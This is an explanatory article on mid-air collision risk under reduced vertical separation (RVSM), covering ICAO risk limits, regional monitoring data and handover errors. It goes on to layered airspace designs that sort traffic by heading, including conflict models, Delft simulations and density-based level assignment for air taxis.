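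That requirement came from solving the same equation for Pz. The 1988 panel had chosen a risk limit of 2.5×10⁻⁹. It assumed a sideways overlap probability of 0.058 and 2.5 head-on passes per flight hour, a rate that left room for traffic growth. With those values, the risk stays within the limit only if Pz is no more than 1.7×10⁻⁸. Engineers then translated this probability into standards for altimeters and autopilots.

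### Why the rarest height errors matter most

An aircraft can be at the wrong height for two technical reasons. The pilot or autopilot may fail to hold the assigned level exactly, so that the altimeter shows 39,100 feet instead of 39,000. The controller can see this because the transponder sends the altimeter's reading to the ground. Or the altimeter may be wrong. If it shows 39,000 feet when the aircraft is at 39,200, the transponder sends the wrong figure too, and neither the crew nor the controller can tell.

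Both errors are usually small. In the European measurements that Moek and Smeltink used, deviations by pilots and autopilots had a standard deviation of about 40 feet. Altimetry errors varied by aircraft type, averaging 61 feet in one direction for one group of Boeing 747s and 47 feet in the other for Airbus A330s.

Errors of this size are harmless when the gap is 1,000 feet. The risk comes from the tail of the distribution, the rare errors of many hundreds of feet, and ordinary flights provide little data on its shape. Suppose height errors have a standard deviation of 80 feet and aircraft are 50 feet high. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), two aircraft at adjacent levels overlap vertically with a probability of about 2×10⁻¹⁷. If they follow a double exponential distribution with the same standard deviation but fatter tails, the probability is about 2×10⁻⁷, which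 is almost ten billion times as high and more than ten times ICAO's limit. Yet under both distributions at least 97% of errors are smaller than 200 feet, so the errors from a modest sample of flights could fit either one.

Analysts would need hundreds of millions of measurements to observe a probability of 1.7×10⁻⁸ directly. Instead, they fit a curve to the data they have and check it against limits for errors of several sizes. Moek and Smeltink obtained these results for the fleet that they expected to fly in African RVSM airspace:

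| Size of height error | ICAO's limit on the share of errors | African estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More than 300 feet | 2.0×10⁻³ | 1.1×10⁻³ |
| More than 500 feet | 3.5×10⁻⁶ | 12.8×10⁻⁶ |
| More than 650 feet | 1.6×10⁻⁷ | 9.4×10⁻⁷ |
| Between 950 and 1,050 feet | 1.7×10⁻⁸ | 0.8×10⁻⁸ |

The fleet failed two of the four checks, but its overall probability of vertical overlap was 1.61×10⁻⁸, just inside the limit. Moek and Smeltink argued that ICAO had derived the four limits from one family of curves, and that real errors probably follow another. European analysts had met the same problem. The argument is reasonable, because errors close to 1,000 feet are the ones that take an aircraft to an adjacent flight level. But the estimate for those errors also comes from fitted curves, and a 5% margin is small for a number that depends so heavily on the choice of curve.

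Monitoring agencies also look for individual aircraft with bad altimeters by comparing each aircraft's true height with the height of its assigned level. According to ICAO's 2026 meeting report, the agencies for North America and the Pacific found 278 aircraft with large altimetry errors between 2016 and 2026. A growing share were private and business aircraft.

### The two-part test

The 1988 limit of 2.5×10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour covers only this technical risk. It excludes the risk from aircraft flying at the wrong level because a controller or pilot made a mistake. Planners preparing the North Atlantic region for RVSM decided that such mistakes deserved at least as much attention as instrument errors. They added a limit of 5×10⁻⁹ on the vertical risk from all causes, and other regions adopted it. An airspace has to meet both limits.

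ICAO's manual treats the frequency of such mistakes as independent of the separation minimum. That is plausible, but the minimum may affect their consequences. A crew that levels off 1,000 feet too early under RVSM is on a level that other aircraft use, whereas under the old spacing it would have been halfway between two levels.

Analysts estimate this operational risk from reports of large height deviations, departures of 300 feet or more from the correct level. They replace Pz in the formula with the share of flying time that aircraft spent at the wrong height, weighted by the probability of vertical overlap there. For two aircraft at the same level, Amai and Nagaoka put that probability at 0.54, about 30 million times the limit for adjacent levels. If height-keeping only just meets the standard, one minute at a wrong level that other aircraft use therefore adds as much risk as about 60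 years of continuous flight at the correct level.

#### Japan

Japan's operational estimate used five reports from a year with 674,000 flight hours. In two of them, crews had moved 400 or 500 feet to follow a TCAS instruction. In another, an aircraft overshot its level by 400 feet. The other two were errors in passing on a flight level, which left aircraft 4,000 feet from their correct levels, for 10 seconds in one case and 120 seconds in the other. Only these two mattered to the estimate, because the other three left at least 500 feet of vertical spacing.

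The operational risk was 2.6×10⁻⁹. Adding the technical risk of 1.5×10⁻⁹ gave a total of 4.1×10⁻⁹, which met the limit of 5×10⁻⁹. The two-minute error accounted for about 92% of the operational risk, and if it had lasted about 45 seconds longer, Japan's total would have exceeded the limit. One such event in a year is compatible with a long-run average of between one in 40 years and more than five a year, so the estimate of 4.1×10⁻⁹ was much less certain than its two significant figures suggest.

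#### Africa

Moek and Smeltink made the corresponding assessment for 53 states in Africa and the Indian Ocean, which planned to adopt RVSM in September 2006. The technical risk was within its limit, but the total risk was not. They concluded that the region needed significant measures to reduce vertical incidents and bring the total risk within its limit. They also thought pilots and controllers had probably failed to report some incidents, in which case the true risk was even higher.

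The study shows why accurate altimeters in one region are little guide to total risk in another. An aircraft carries its altimeter error wherever it flies, so Moek and Smeltink could use measurements from Europe. But mistakes depend on local radio and radar coverage and on how neighbouring control centres work together, and only local reports can reveal them. Traffic data were also incomplete, because Libya, Egypt and the Democratic Republic of Congo had supplied none that the study could use. The calculation kept the passing frequencies of the old system, which was a cautious assumption because spreading the same traffic over thirteen levels should reduce them.

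### What monitoring finds now

ICAO's regional groups repeat the assessment every year. The 2026 meeting report has 2025 estimates for nine areas with substantial traffic, in fatal accidents per billion flight hours. In these units, the limits are 2.5 for technical risk and 5 for total risk.

| Airspace | Technical | Operational | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific | 0.09 | 7.96 | 8.05 |
| Japan | 0.35 | 2.86 | 3.21 |
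| Australia and nearby islands | 0.10 | 2.10 | 2.20 |
| Indonesia | 0.15 | 2.03 | 2.17 |
| South-east Asia | 1.36 | 0.46 | 1.82 |
| South Asia and Indian Ocean | 1.03 | 0.11 | 1.14 |
| Mongolia | 0.76 | 0.28 | 1.04 |
| North-east Asia (Incheon) | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| China | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

All nine areas easily met the technical limit, and only the Pacific exceeded the limit on total risk. In six of the nine, operational errors contributed more risk than instruments. ICAO's *2025 Asia Pacific Consolidated Safety Report* (2026) combines the areas into two. When its figures are weighted by flight hours, operational errors account for about three-quarters of the total risk.

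South Asia, South-east Asia and Mongolia are exceptions. Their operational risk may really be low, or people there may report fewer of their mistakes. South Asia and the Indian Ocean produced one report per 37,000 flight hours in 2025, while Indonesia produced one per 4,300. The agency that monitors all three noted that several control centres had sent in months of reports showing no deviations, and raised the possibility of under-reporting. Myanmar sent no reports for 2025. ICAO's monitoring for the Middle East in 2025 also found too few reports of large height deviations, although both limits were met. Under-reporting makes a region look safer than it is, so a region that improves its reporting will look more dangerous.

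#### Mistakes at the boundary

The most common cause is a mistake when one control centre hands an aircraft over to the next. Typically, the first centre changes the aircraft's level and forgets to tell the second, which then plans traffic around the wrong level. *Elevated Risk of Mid Air Collision at Airspace Boundaries in RVSM Airspace* (2025), a notice from Malaysia's aviation regulator, CAAM, to airlines and control centres, is about these errors.

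The number of these errors is a poor guide to their risk, because the estimate also depends on how long they last. In Asia, centres reported 458 in 2025, lasting 86 minutes in total, or 11 seconds each on average. In the Pacific area, which here includes Japan, they reported only 70, but these lasted 166 minutes in total, or more than two minutes each on average. If the receiving controller notices the mistake before the aircraft crosses the boundary, the error has zero duration and adds nothing to the estimate. At the handover point between Incheon and Shanghai, controllers caught all 86 deviations in 2025 before the boundary, which the consolidated report attributes to surveillance and a direct telephone line. Over the open ocean, controllers have fewer chances to notice that an aircraft is not where they expect it.

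As in the Japanese study, a few long events dominate the risk. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency counted 65 large height deviations in 2023, of which 23 had a duration above zero. In one case, the Colombo centre told Melbourne that an aircraft would arrive at FL 310 when it was at FL 330. The error lasted 13 minutes and accounted for almost half of the year's operational risk.

### When a region exceeds the limit

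At the Pacific's present traffic, a rate of 8.05 per billion flight hours means one collision about every 127 years, and the limit means one about every 204 years. Authorities therefore have to act on the estimate rather than wait for accidents to confirm it.

Exceeding the limit does not bring back 2,000-foot spacing. The ICAO manual tells regional planners to find the causes of the excess risk and take remedial action until the estimate falls to the target. It does advise controllers to consider suspending RVSM during long periods of severe turbulence. The Pacific area exceeded the limit every year from 2016 to 2019 and again in 2025, with RVSM in force throughout.

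The remedies have helped on the busiest Pacific routes, between Hawaii and the North American mainland. Controllers there received a tool that checks for conflicts caused by wrong handover information, although they have to start each check themselves. The number of deviations barely changed, from 40 in 2024 to 42 in 2025, but their total duration halved. The estimated risk fell from 15.1 to 6.4 per billion flight hours, which is still above the limit. Honolulu's control centre plans to switch to a new automation system in 2027.

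Elsewhere, the most common remedy is a data link that passes handover details from one centre's computer to the next, so that nobody has to read them out over the telephone. Manila and Ujung Pandang, in Indonesia, have had such a link since 2020, but their boundary still met the criteria for a risk hot spot in 2025. A simpler change may have helped between Manila and Fukuoka. Manila now sends the details 20 minutes before an aircraft reaches the boundary instead of 30, which lets one sector handle the transfer instead of two. Reported deviations there fell from four in 2024 to one in 2025, though numbers this small could have fallen by chance.

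### What the calculation leaves out

The Reich model assumes that no one takes avoiding action. In practice, a controller who sees an aircraft at the wrong level can end the error sooner and turn other traffic away from it. The estimates account for the shorter error but not for the diverted traffic, so they probably overstate operational risk where radar coverage is good.

The model also leaves out TCAS, in line with ICAO's general rule. This matters much more for operational risk than for technical risk. If two aircraft cruise at the same level by mistake, their transponders report the same altitude and TCAS can respond. If a faulty altimeter has brought them together, their reported altitudes still differ by 1,000 feet, so TCAS detects no danger. Technical risk therefore needs a strict limit of its own, even though it is usually the smaller part. TCAS also adds to the count of deviations,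 since 34 of the large height deviations in Asia and the Pacific in 2025 came from crews correctly following its instructions.

#### Navigation that is too accurate

Sideways errors make a collision less likely when aircraft have lost their vertical separation, because one is less likely to be exactly above the other. The 1988 panel assumed that aircraft would stray from the centre of a route with a standard deviation of 0.3 nautical miles, about 1,800 feet. Satellite navigation is far more precise. If the standard deviation fell to a tenth of the panel's figure, the probability of sideways overlap would rise from 0.058 to between 0.4 and 0.5, depending on the shape of the distribution. The technical risk would be seven to nine times as high, even if traffic and altimeters stayed the same.

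In the Japanese radar data, some aircraft were as far as 20 miles from the centre of the route, and the overall standard deviation was 2.3 miles. Yet the probability of overlap was 0.091, higher than the panel had assumed, because about four-fifths of the aircraft flew within a narrow band around the centre line. Amai and Nagaoka expected this probability to rise as more aircraft used GPS.

The ICAO manual tells planners to watch for this loss of sideways scatter. Under its rules, an airspace may have twice the passing frequency if its probability of sideways overlap is half as large, so, oddly, less accurate navigation allows more traffic. It is better for aircraft to fly deliberately to one side of the centre line, which keeps the benefits of accurate navigation without stacking them all in the same vertical plane. Amai and Nagaoka suggested such offsets but warned that they could add to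 the workload of pilots and controllers. In most areas, the low technical estimates for 2025 suggest that better height-keeping or lighter traffic has so far made up for the lost scatter.

#### Local peaks and new kinds of error

The estimates are averages over a year and a large area. ICAO asks for the passing frequency across the three busiest adjacent control centres, which limits how much quiet regions can lower the figure. A single crowded crossing could still be much riskier than the average. The formula for vertical overlap also assumes that two aircraft's height errors are independent, which would be wrong if a single cause, such as severe turbulence, affected both.

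Estimates of operational risk come from records of human control, as do the factors that convert near misses to collisions. Software that handled every transfer between centres might eliminate most of the errors that now dominate the Pacific estimate, but it could also fail in ways that those records barely cover. In the longest Pacific deviation of 2025, a technical fault in a handover led to an aircraft spending 64 minutes at a level that the controllers did not expect. It was one of 147 events but accounted for a sixth of all the time at wrong levels. The route structure in that part of the ocean limited the event's contribution to the risk estimate, and engineers have since changed the software.

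## Why does sorting traffic by flight level reduce conflicts?

The 1,000-foot minimum determines how many flight levels fit into a block of airspace, but not which flights should use each one. Fewer aircraft come into conflict when all those at a level fly in roughly the same direction than when they fly in every direction. Researchers use the term intrinsic safety for a reduction in conflicts that comes from the design of the airspace, before any controller, pilot or computer acts.

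Sorting traffic by flight level reduces conflicts in two ways, according to research, much of it from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Levels divide the traffic into smaller groups, so fewer pairs of aircraft can meet. If the levels are assigned by direction, the aircraft in each group also fly closer to parallel, so they approach one another more slowly.

### From two directions to eight

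Airliners already follow a simple version of this called the semicircular rule, which assigns odd levels to eastbound traffic and even levels to westbound traffic. But each level still includes headings across half the compass, so an aircraft flying just east of north can share a level with one flying just east of south and meet it almost head-on. The two airliners in the first example, heading north-east and south-east, also shared a level under this rule.

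*Three-dimensional conflict count models for unstructured and layered airspace designs* (Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2018) studies a stricter design called Layers. Its narrowest form splits the compass into eight 45-degree ranges and gives each its own level. The two airliners would then cruise at different levels, so their conflict would not arise. The levels are 1,100 feet apart, 100 feet more than the minimum separation, to allow for aircraft that slightly overshoot when they level off.

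Eight levels make a complete set. If there is room for two sets, short flights use the lower one and long flights use the upper one. Aircraft fly straight to their destinations. They are exempt from the heading rule while climbing or descending, because otherwise they would have to spiral up to their level.

### The gas model

To estimate how many conflicts a design prevents, analysts treat aircraft like the molecules of a gas, which move in straight lines and meet by chance. The number of conflicts at any moment is the number of pairs multiplied by the probability that a pair is in conflict:

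conflicts = N(N − 1)/2 × p

N is the number of aircraft. To find p, imagine watching one aircraft from the cockpit of another at the same level. It seems to move at the relative speed of the two, Vr, so during the look-ahead time t it covers a distance of Vr × t. It will come closer than the separation minimum S if it starts anywhere in a strip of that length and a width of 2S. If it is equally likely to be anywhere in an airspace of area A, the probability is the area of the strip divided by A:

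p = 2 × S × E(Vr) × t ÷ A

E(Vr) is the average relative speed over all pairs. For two aircraft that both fly at speed V, with headings that differ by an angle θ, the relative speed is 2V × sin(θ/2). It is zero for parallel tracks and 2V for opposite ones. If headings are spread evenly over a range α, small differences are more common than large ones, and a difference of θ has a probability density of (2/α)(1 − θ/α). Averaging the relative speed over all differences from zero to α gives:

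E(Vr) = (8V/α) × (1 − (2/α) × sin(α/2))

Here α is in radians, so 360 degrees is 2π and 45 degrees is π/4. With all headings allowed, the average relative speed is 4V/π, or 1.27 times the aircraft's speed. For narrow heading ranges it is close to αV/3, so halving the range roughly halves the relative speed.

#### A worked example

Suppose that 100 aircraft are cruising at 450 knots over 40,000 square nautical miles, a square with sides of 200 miles. The separation minimum is 5 miles and the look-ahead time is five minutes, or one-twelfth of an hour. If all of them share one level, there are 4,950 pairs and the average relative speed is 573 knots. The probability of conflict for each pair is then:

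p = 2 × 5 × 573 × (1/12) ÷ 40,000 = 0.0119

This gives about 59 conflicts at any moment. The table compares it with two ways of using eight levels, both averaging 12.5 aircraft per level.

| Arrangement | Pairs that share a level | Average relative speed | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 4,950 | 573 knots | 59 |
| Eight levels, chosen at random | 575 | 573 knots | 6.9 |
| Eight levels, sorted by heading | 575 | 117 knots | 1.4 |

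Using eight levels removes 88% of the conflicts, and sorting the traffic by heading removes 80% of the rest. The semicircular rule, which only separates eastbound from westbound traffic, gains much less from sorting. *How Do Layered Airspace Design Parameters Affect Airspace Capacity and Safety?* (Hoekstra, Maas and colleagues, 2016) calculated that, for 100 aircraft, applying the rule on ten levels cut conflicts by a factor of about 15 compared with a single level. The ten levels accounted for a factor of 11, and the sorting removed only 27% of the remaining conflicts.

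Like collisions, conflicts grow roughly with the square of the traffic, so sorting raises capacity by less than it reduces conflicts. In the worked example, the eight sorted levels could hold about 630 aircraft before producing the 59 conflicts that 100 aircraft produce on one level. That is about six times as many aircraft, although sorting reduces conflicts by a factor of 42 at equal traffic. Hoekstra and colleagues also point out that this quadratic growth matters most to a central controller, who must handle every pair, and less to an individual aircraft, which is involved only in its own conflicts.

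Sorting by heading makes losses of separation less frequent but longer. If nobody intervened, an average loss in the worked example would last about 49 seconds with mixed headings and about four minutes with sorted ones, because nearly parallel aircraft take longer to move apart. With a fifth as many losses, each lasting five times as long, the total time spent too close would stay the same. Collisions would still fall by the same 80% as conflicts, because their rate also depends on relative speed. A study that measured only time below the separation minimum would miss this benefit.

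### Testing the model

Hoekstra and colleagues first tested the formula for level flight. They placed 150 aircraft at random in a square with sides of 1,500 miles, counted the conflicts, and repeated this at least 10,000 times. The averages closely followed the predicted curve.

Sunil and colleagues then simulated more realistic flights in BlueSky, an open-source traffic simulator from Delft. They ran three fast-time experiments, with 950,000 flights in the first and 1.15 million in each of the others. Every aircraft was a Boeing 747-400. Flights climbed into a block of airspace with sides of 400 miles, cruised at one of eight levels and descended after 200 to 250 miles. Between 80 and 1,600 were in the air at once. The aircraft knew one another's positions perfectly but took no avoiding action, because the purpose was to count the conflicts that the design itself failed to prevent.

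The first experiment varied the range of headings allowed on each level. The table shows how much this reduced conflicts between cruising aircraft, compared with eight levels open to all headings. The relative speeds are for aircraft flying at 450 knots, as in the worked example.

| Headings allowed per level | Levels that suit a given heading | Average relative speed | Reduction predicted | Reduction in simulation |
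|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360° | 8 | 573 knots | – | – |
| 180° | 4 | 416 knots | 27.3% | 27.9% |
| 90° | 2 | 228 knots | 60.1% | 63.3% |
| 45° | 1 | 117 knots | 79.6% | 79.2% |

The formula agrees very well with the simulation, but the simulated traffic fit the model's assumptions. Headings were evenly spread and, in this experiment, all aircraft flew at 400 knots. When speeds varied between 350 and 450 knots, the 45-degree design had about 12% more conflicts between cruising aircraft than the formula predicted, because fast aircraft caught up with slow ones on the same level. Calculating the average relative speed numerically from the actual speeds reduced the error to about 1%.

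Other departures from the ideal matter more. In further simulations, *Analyzing and Modeling Capacity for Decentralized Air Traffic Control* (Sunil, 2019) found that the formula became much less accurate when aircraft bunched together in some places or at some altitudes. Uneven headings reduced its accuracy less. Adjusting the model for the actual distribution of traffic restored its accuracy, but planners need to know that distribution first.

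#### Levels compared with free choice of altitude

The fall from 59 conflicts to 7 in the worked example overstates what levels achieve in practice, because its baseline puts all the traffic at one altitude, which no one would do. Sunil and colleagues used a fairer baseline, unstructured airspace in which each aircraft cruised at the altitude that suited its trip length. At the highest traffic density, eight fixed levels open to all headings had 35.5% fewer total conflicts than this baseline.

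Fixed levels reduce conflicts because they leave no aircraft at in-between altitudes. If aircraft choose altitudes freely within the 7,700 feet that the eight levels spanned, about a quarter of all pairs are less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. With fixed levels, only the one in eight pairs that share a level are that close. So among cruising aircraft, fixed levels roughly halve the number of conflicts, even without sorting by direction.

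### Climbing and descending aircraft

Sorting by heading does nothing for aircraft that are changing level. A climbing aircraft passes through levels where the traffic flies in other directions, so its average relative speed stays at the unsorted value. To include such aircraft, Sunil and colleagues replaced the strip in the gas model with a volume:

p = (4 × S × H × E(Vr) + π × S² × E(Vz)) × t ÷ B

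H is the vertical minimum, E(Vz) is the average relative vertical speed, and B is the volume of the airspace. The first term represents a box 2S wide and 2H high sweeping forward, and the second represents a disc of radius S sweeping up or down.

In the first experiment, about 18% of the aircraft were climbing or descending at any moment. When each flight level was limited to a 45-degree range of headings, these aircraft were involved in 77.8% of all conflicts. The published settings and results imply that a cruising aircraft and a climbing or descending one were about seven times as likely to be in conflict as two cruising aircraft.

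This limits what sorting can achieve. Narrowing the range from 360 to 45 degrees cut conflicts between cruising aircraft by 79%, but total conflicts by only about 46%. Halving the range again, to 22.5 degrees, would remove about half of the remaining conflicts between cruising aircraft, or 11% of all remaining conflicts, and would double the number of levels in a complete set.

Part of the 77.8% comes from how the simulator detected conflicts. It projected each aircraft's current motion five minutes ahead, without accounting for where the aircraft planned to level off. The simulated aircraft climbed at about 2,000 feet a minute, so the projection covered almost 10,000 feet and could reach levels the aircraft would never enter. A system with access to flight plans would discard some of these conflicts. The main point would still hold, because climbing aircraft do cross the levels below their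 own.

The second experiment varied the angle of climb and descent. At 1.4 degrees, 60% of aircraft were cruising at any moment, compared with 92% at 5.6 degrees. With the 45-degree design, steeper climbs substantially reduced total conflicts because aircraft spent less time crossing other levels. In unstructured airspace, the angle made little difference. The model was least reliable in this experiment. At the steepest angle, it predicted about 1.7 times as many conflicts between cruising and climbing or descending aircraft as the simulation produced. Sunil and colleagues attribute this to the model assuming traffic above and below the simulated block, where the simulation had none.

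### When one solution causes the next conflict

These counts leave out what happens when aircraft start to avoid one another. In dense traffic, a turn that resolves one conflict can create another. Researchers compare the number of conflicts in two runs of the same traffic, one with avoiding action and one without:

domino effect = conflicts with avoiding action ÷ conflicts without it − 1

A value of 0.5 means the manoeuvres led to 50% more conflicts than if every aircraft had flown straight. A negative value means the manoeuvres prevented more conflicts than they caused.

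*The Effect of a Layered Airspace Concept on Conflict Probability and Capacity* (Tra, 2016) uses this measure to estimate the density at which such chain reactions would spread without limit. The simulations covered fast, high-altitude traffic in which aircraft kept themselves apart without a controller.

| Airspace | Estimated maximum, aircraft per 10,000 square nautical miles |
|---|---|
| No fixed levels | 81 |
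| Levels open to all headings | 168 |
| 180° per level | 162 |
| 90° per level | 200 |
| 45° per level | 215 |

Fixed levels alone doubled the estimated capacity, and sorting into 45-degree ranges added another 28%. The estimate was slightly lower for 180 degrees than for 360, which is probably an estimation error because nothing in the gas model explains it. The estimates also depend on how aircraft resolve their conflicts. Under a second set of priority rules, the estimate for 45 degrees fell from 215 to 135, while the estimate without fixed levels fell only from 81 to 73, so the advantage of Layers shrank from 2.7 times to 1.8 times.

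### Four ways to organise traffic over a city

Before these studies, the European Union's Metropolis project tested Layers for small personal aircraft, a use similar to air taxis. *The Influence of Traffic Structure on Airspace Capacity* (Sunil, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2016) describes the setting, a fictional city with 1,600 take-off and landing sites spread over 1,600 square nautical miles. Some runs simulated a morning rush hour, with traffic converging on the commercial districts, and others simulated an evening rush hour. Between 2,625 and 4,875 aircraft were in the air at once. They flew at about 120 knots and had to stay at least 820 feet apart horizontally or 150 feet apart vertically.

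The project compared four designs:

- **Full Mix** had no structure. Aircraft flew straight to their destinations at their most efficient altitude.
- **Layers** had two sets of eight levels, 300 feet apart, with 45 degrees of heading per level.
- **Zones** had one-way rings and spokes, like the ring roads and main roads of a city.
- **Tubes** had a fixed network of routes on 13 layers. Each flight reserved a time slot at every junction before take-off.

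In the first three designs, aircraft detected conflicts up to 60 seconds ahead and resolved them without a controller, while flights in Tubes relied on their reserved slots.

*Analysis of Airspace Structure and Capacity for Decentralized Separation Using Fast-Time Simulations* (Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues, 2017) reported the full results from two experiments with more than eleven million flights. Full Mix and Layers had far fewer conflicts and losses of separation per flight than Zones and Tubes, and Layers was the safest of the four. The domino effect stayed negative in Layers at every traffic level, but it rose to about 0.5 in Full Mix and rose sharply in Zones at the highest demand.

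The Tubes design could not handle the traffic. At the highest demand, it handled fewer flights than the other designs did at the second-lowest demand. When its planner found no free route, it delayed the flight by up to 30 minutes and then cancelled it. Tubes also had many losses of separation because its planner did not account for wind. The simulated winds of 12 to 22 knots pushed aircraft out of their slots, which had little margin.

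This comparison put Tubes at a disadvantage, because it would have done better with a planner that allowed for wind or aircraft that could correct for it in flight. Wider margins would have reduced throughput further, however. A second experiment added up to 32 "rogue" aircraft that flew haphazardly and did not avoid other aircraft. In Tubes, the other aircraft could now change speed to avoid the rogues, but this made them miss their slots and created new conflicts between them. In the other three designs, the total number of losses of separation per flight barely changed.

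The results for Zones are more useful for judging sorting by level. Zones also grouped aircraft by direction, but horizontally instead of by altitude. Aircraft had to take longer routes and converged where the rings met the spokes. Layers kept the horizontal routes straight and avoided those bottlenecks. Sunil and colleagues concluded that a structure has to suit the pattern of demand, so a fixed network might do better where most traffic follows a few routes.

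Even the better designs were far from safe enough for passengers. With avoiding action, aircraft in Full Mix, Layers and Zones resolved more than 90% of conflicts without a loss of separation. But each flight met many conflicts at these densities, so a failure rate of even a few per cent would mean frequent losses of separation. The experiment ranked four ways of organising traffic but did not show that any of them could meet a target level of safety.

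The follow-up project, *Metropolis II*, moved to dense traffic in constrained urban airspace, where straight routes are often unavailable. It aimed to combine strategic deconfliction, tactical deconfliction and capacity management in one system, on the grounds that airspace design, flight planning and separation depend more on one another as density rises.

### What sorting costs

#### Less efficient altitudes

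Under the semicircular rule with 1,000-foot spacing, the levels for one direction are 2,000 feet apart, so an airliner can usually cruise within 1,000 feet of its best altitude. In the 45-degree design, they are 8,800 feet apart, so an airliner may have to cruise as much as 4,400 feet from its best altitude. The airspace between FL 290 and FL 410 has room for only one complete set of levels, so many flights would have only one level available. A jet's best altitude also rises as it burns fuel and becomes lighter. Crews can now follow that rise in steps of 2,000 feet, but they could rarely climb 8,800 feet at once.

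In the Metropolis simulations, aircraft in Layers used only slightly more energy than those in Full Mix. Sunil cautions that this may be because the flights were short, about 30 miles on average, and that longer cruises could widen the gap. The result is therefore of little use for estimating how much extra fuel airliners would burn.

One compromise is to allow a wider range of headings at each level. With eight levels, a 90-degree range gives each flight a choice of two levels and still removes about 60% of the conflicts between cruising aircraft. Narrowing the range to 45 degrees raises that share by only 20 percentage points and leaves each flight with one level.

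#### More climbs and descents

Narrow heading ranges also force some aircraft to change level on the way. The shortest route from London to New York starts on a heading of about 288 degrees and ends on about 231. The flight counts as westbound throughout under the semicircular rule, but the 45-degree design would require it to change level when its heading passed 270 degrees. It would cross other traffic as it changed level, adding conflicts of the kind that sorting cannot reduce. The Delft simulations of airliners avoided the problem by using straight trips of no more than 250 miles.

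#### Uneven use of levels

Real traffic is not spread evenly across all headings. Suppose that half of the 100 aircraft in the worked example have headings within a single 45-degree range. One level then holds 50 aircraft, and the other seven hold about seven each. The gas model gives 3.4 conflicts, compared with 1.4 for evenly spread traffic. With randomly assigned levels, the same aircraft would have 5.9 conflicts. Sorting still reduces conflicts, but by a factor of less than two instead of five.

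Hoekstra and colleagues suggest giving busy directions more levels. If the busy range had four of the eight levels and the other headings shared the rest, the number of conflicts would fall to about 1.9. But the busy direction over a city may reverse between morning and evening, so a table of levels that suits one rush hour would suit the other badly. Planners would have to change the table during the day, with aircraft already in the air, or let software choose a level for each flight.

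## How does software choose a flight level for each flight?

Software can choose a level for each flight separately by forecasting where other aircraft will be and picking the level with the least traffic along the route. A table that assigns levels by heading, in contrast, sends flights to the same levels however crowded they are. When every level is crowded, some programs hold the flight on the ground, while others change its route or move aircraft that already have a level.

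Vesel (2024), in *Autonomous Decision Making for Air Taxi Networks*, simulated a program of this kind for a city's fleet of pilotless air taxis. The aircraft broadcast their positions to one central computer, which controls them all. Every ten seconds, the computer matches aircraft to waiting passengers, chooses flight levels for aircraft about to take off and steers those in the air. Each aircraft keeps its level until it lands.

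### A density score for each level

The program first predicts every airborne aircraft's position at ten-second steps over the next 200 seconds, assuming each flies directly to its destination. At the simulated speed of 90 metres a second, the forecast covers 18 km. An aircraft may turn to avoid another, so the program spreads each predicted position into a Gaussian, a bell-shaped hill that is highest at the predicted point. The hill widens with each step because the forecast becomes less certain.

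For each level and each step, the program adds these hills together on a grid map of the city. The value in a grid cell is the density of aircraft expected there at that moment. The program then traces the new flight through the grids, reading the density where the flight would be after ten seconds, after twenty, and so on. The sum is the level's risk score, and the flight gets the level with the lowest one. If the hills are circular, the score is:

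score = sum of exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²) ÷ (2πσ²)

The sum runs over every step and every aircraft on the level. At each step, d is the distance between that aircraft and the new flight, and σ is the spread of the forecast, which grows with time ahead. Doubling σ cuts the amount added by a direct encounter (d = 0) to a quarter, so an encounter predicted for three minutes ahead adds much less to the score than one predicted for twenty seconds ahead.

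For example, suppose that a new flight will pass through grid cells A, B, C and D in its first 40 seconds, and that two levels are available. Level 1 has one aircraft, due at cell C at the same moment as the new flight. Level 2 has two aircraft that cross the route when the new flight is elsewhere. The densities here are invented:

| Seconds after take-off | Cell | Density on level 1 | Density on level 2 |
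|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 0 | 0.05 |
| 20 | B | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 30 | C | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 40 | D | 0.05 | 0 |
| Score | | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The program chooses level 2, even though it has more aircraft. It adds the new flight to the grids for level 2 and moves on to the next departure.

The order of departures can change the result. Suppose a second flight scores 0.30 on level 1 and 0.10 on level 2, and that sharing a level with the first flight would add 0.40. The first flight is already on level 2, so the second would score 0.50 there and goes to level 1 instead. The combined score for both flights is then 0.50. If the program had started with the second flight, it would have put that flight on level 2 and the first on level 1, for a total of 0.60. Assigning flights one at a time is quick but doesn't always find the best combination.

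Grouping flights by heading also doesn't improve the score, which measures the expected time a flight spends near other aircraft. Grouping reduces collisions without reducing that time, so a program that minimises density alone would not capture this benefit.

### The New York test

Vesel tested the choice of level against a program that picked levels at random, using 100 air taxis and 16 vertiports (take-off and landing sites) on a map of New York City 40 km across. The vertiports were imaginary and placed at random, but more densely where more people live. A loss of separation meant two aircraft within half a nautical mile of each other, and a near mid-air collision (NMAC) meant two within 500 feet. Neither definition had a vertical limit. The rates are per aircraft-hour.

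| Levels | NMACs, random level | NMACs, density score | Losses of separation, random level | Losses of separation, density score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.391 | 0.209 | 9.61 | 8.36 |
| 3 | 0.259 | 0.132 | 6.42 | 5.05 |
| 4 | 0.190 | 0.095 | 4.82 | 3.47 |

The random results are a useful check on the simulator. If aircraft choose levels at random, the chance that two of them share one is 1 divided by the number of levels, so each rate multiplied by the number of levels should stay constant. It nearly does, at 0.78, 0.78 and 0.76 for NMACs and 19.2, 19.3 and 19.3 for losses of separation.

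Choosing levels by density score instead of at random cut NMACs by 47% with two levels, 49% with three and 50% with four. With two levels, the density score reduced NMACs almost as much as doubling the number of levels did, giving 0.209 compared with 0.190 for random choice among four. Losses of separation fell much less, by 13%, 21% and 28% respectively.

However, random choice is a weak baseline. With four levels and evenly spread headings, the gas model predicts that a fixed table that assigns levels by heading would remove about 60% of the conflicts that random choice leaves. The table would probably remove fewer in practice, because headings between real vertiports would not be evenly spread, but the experiment does not show that software does better than the table.

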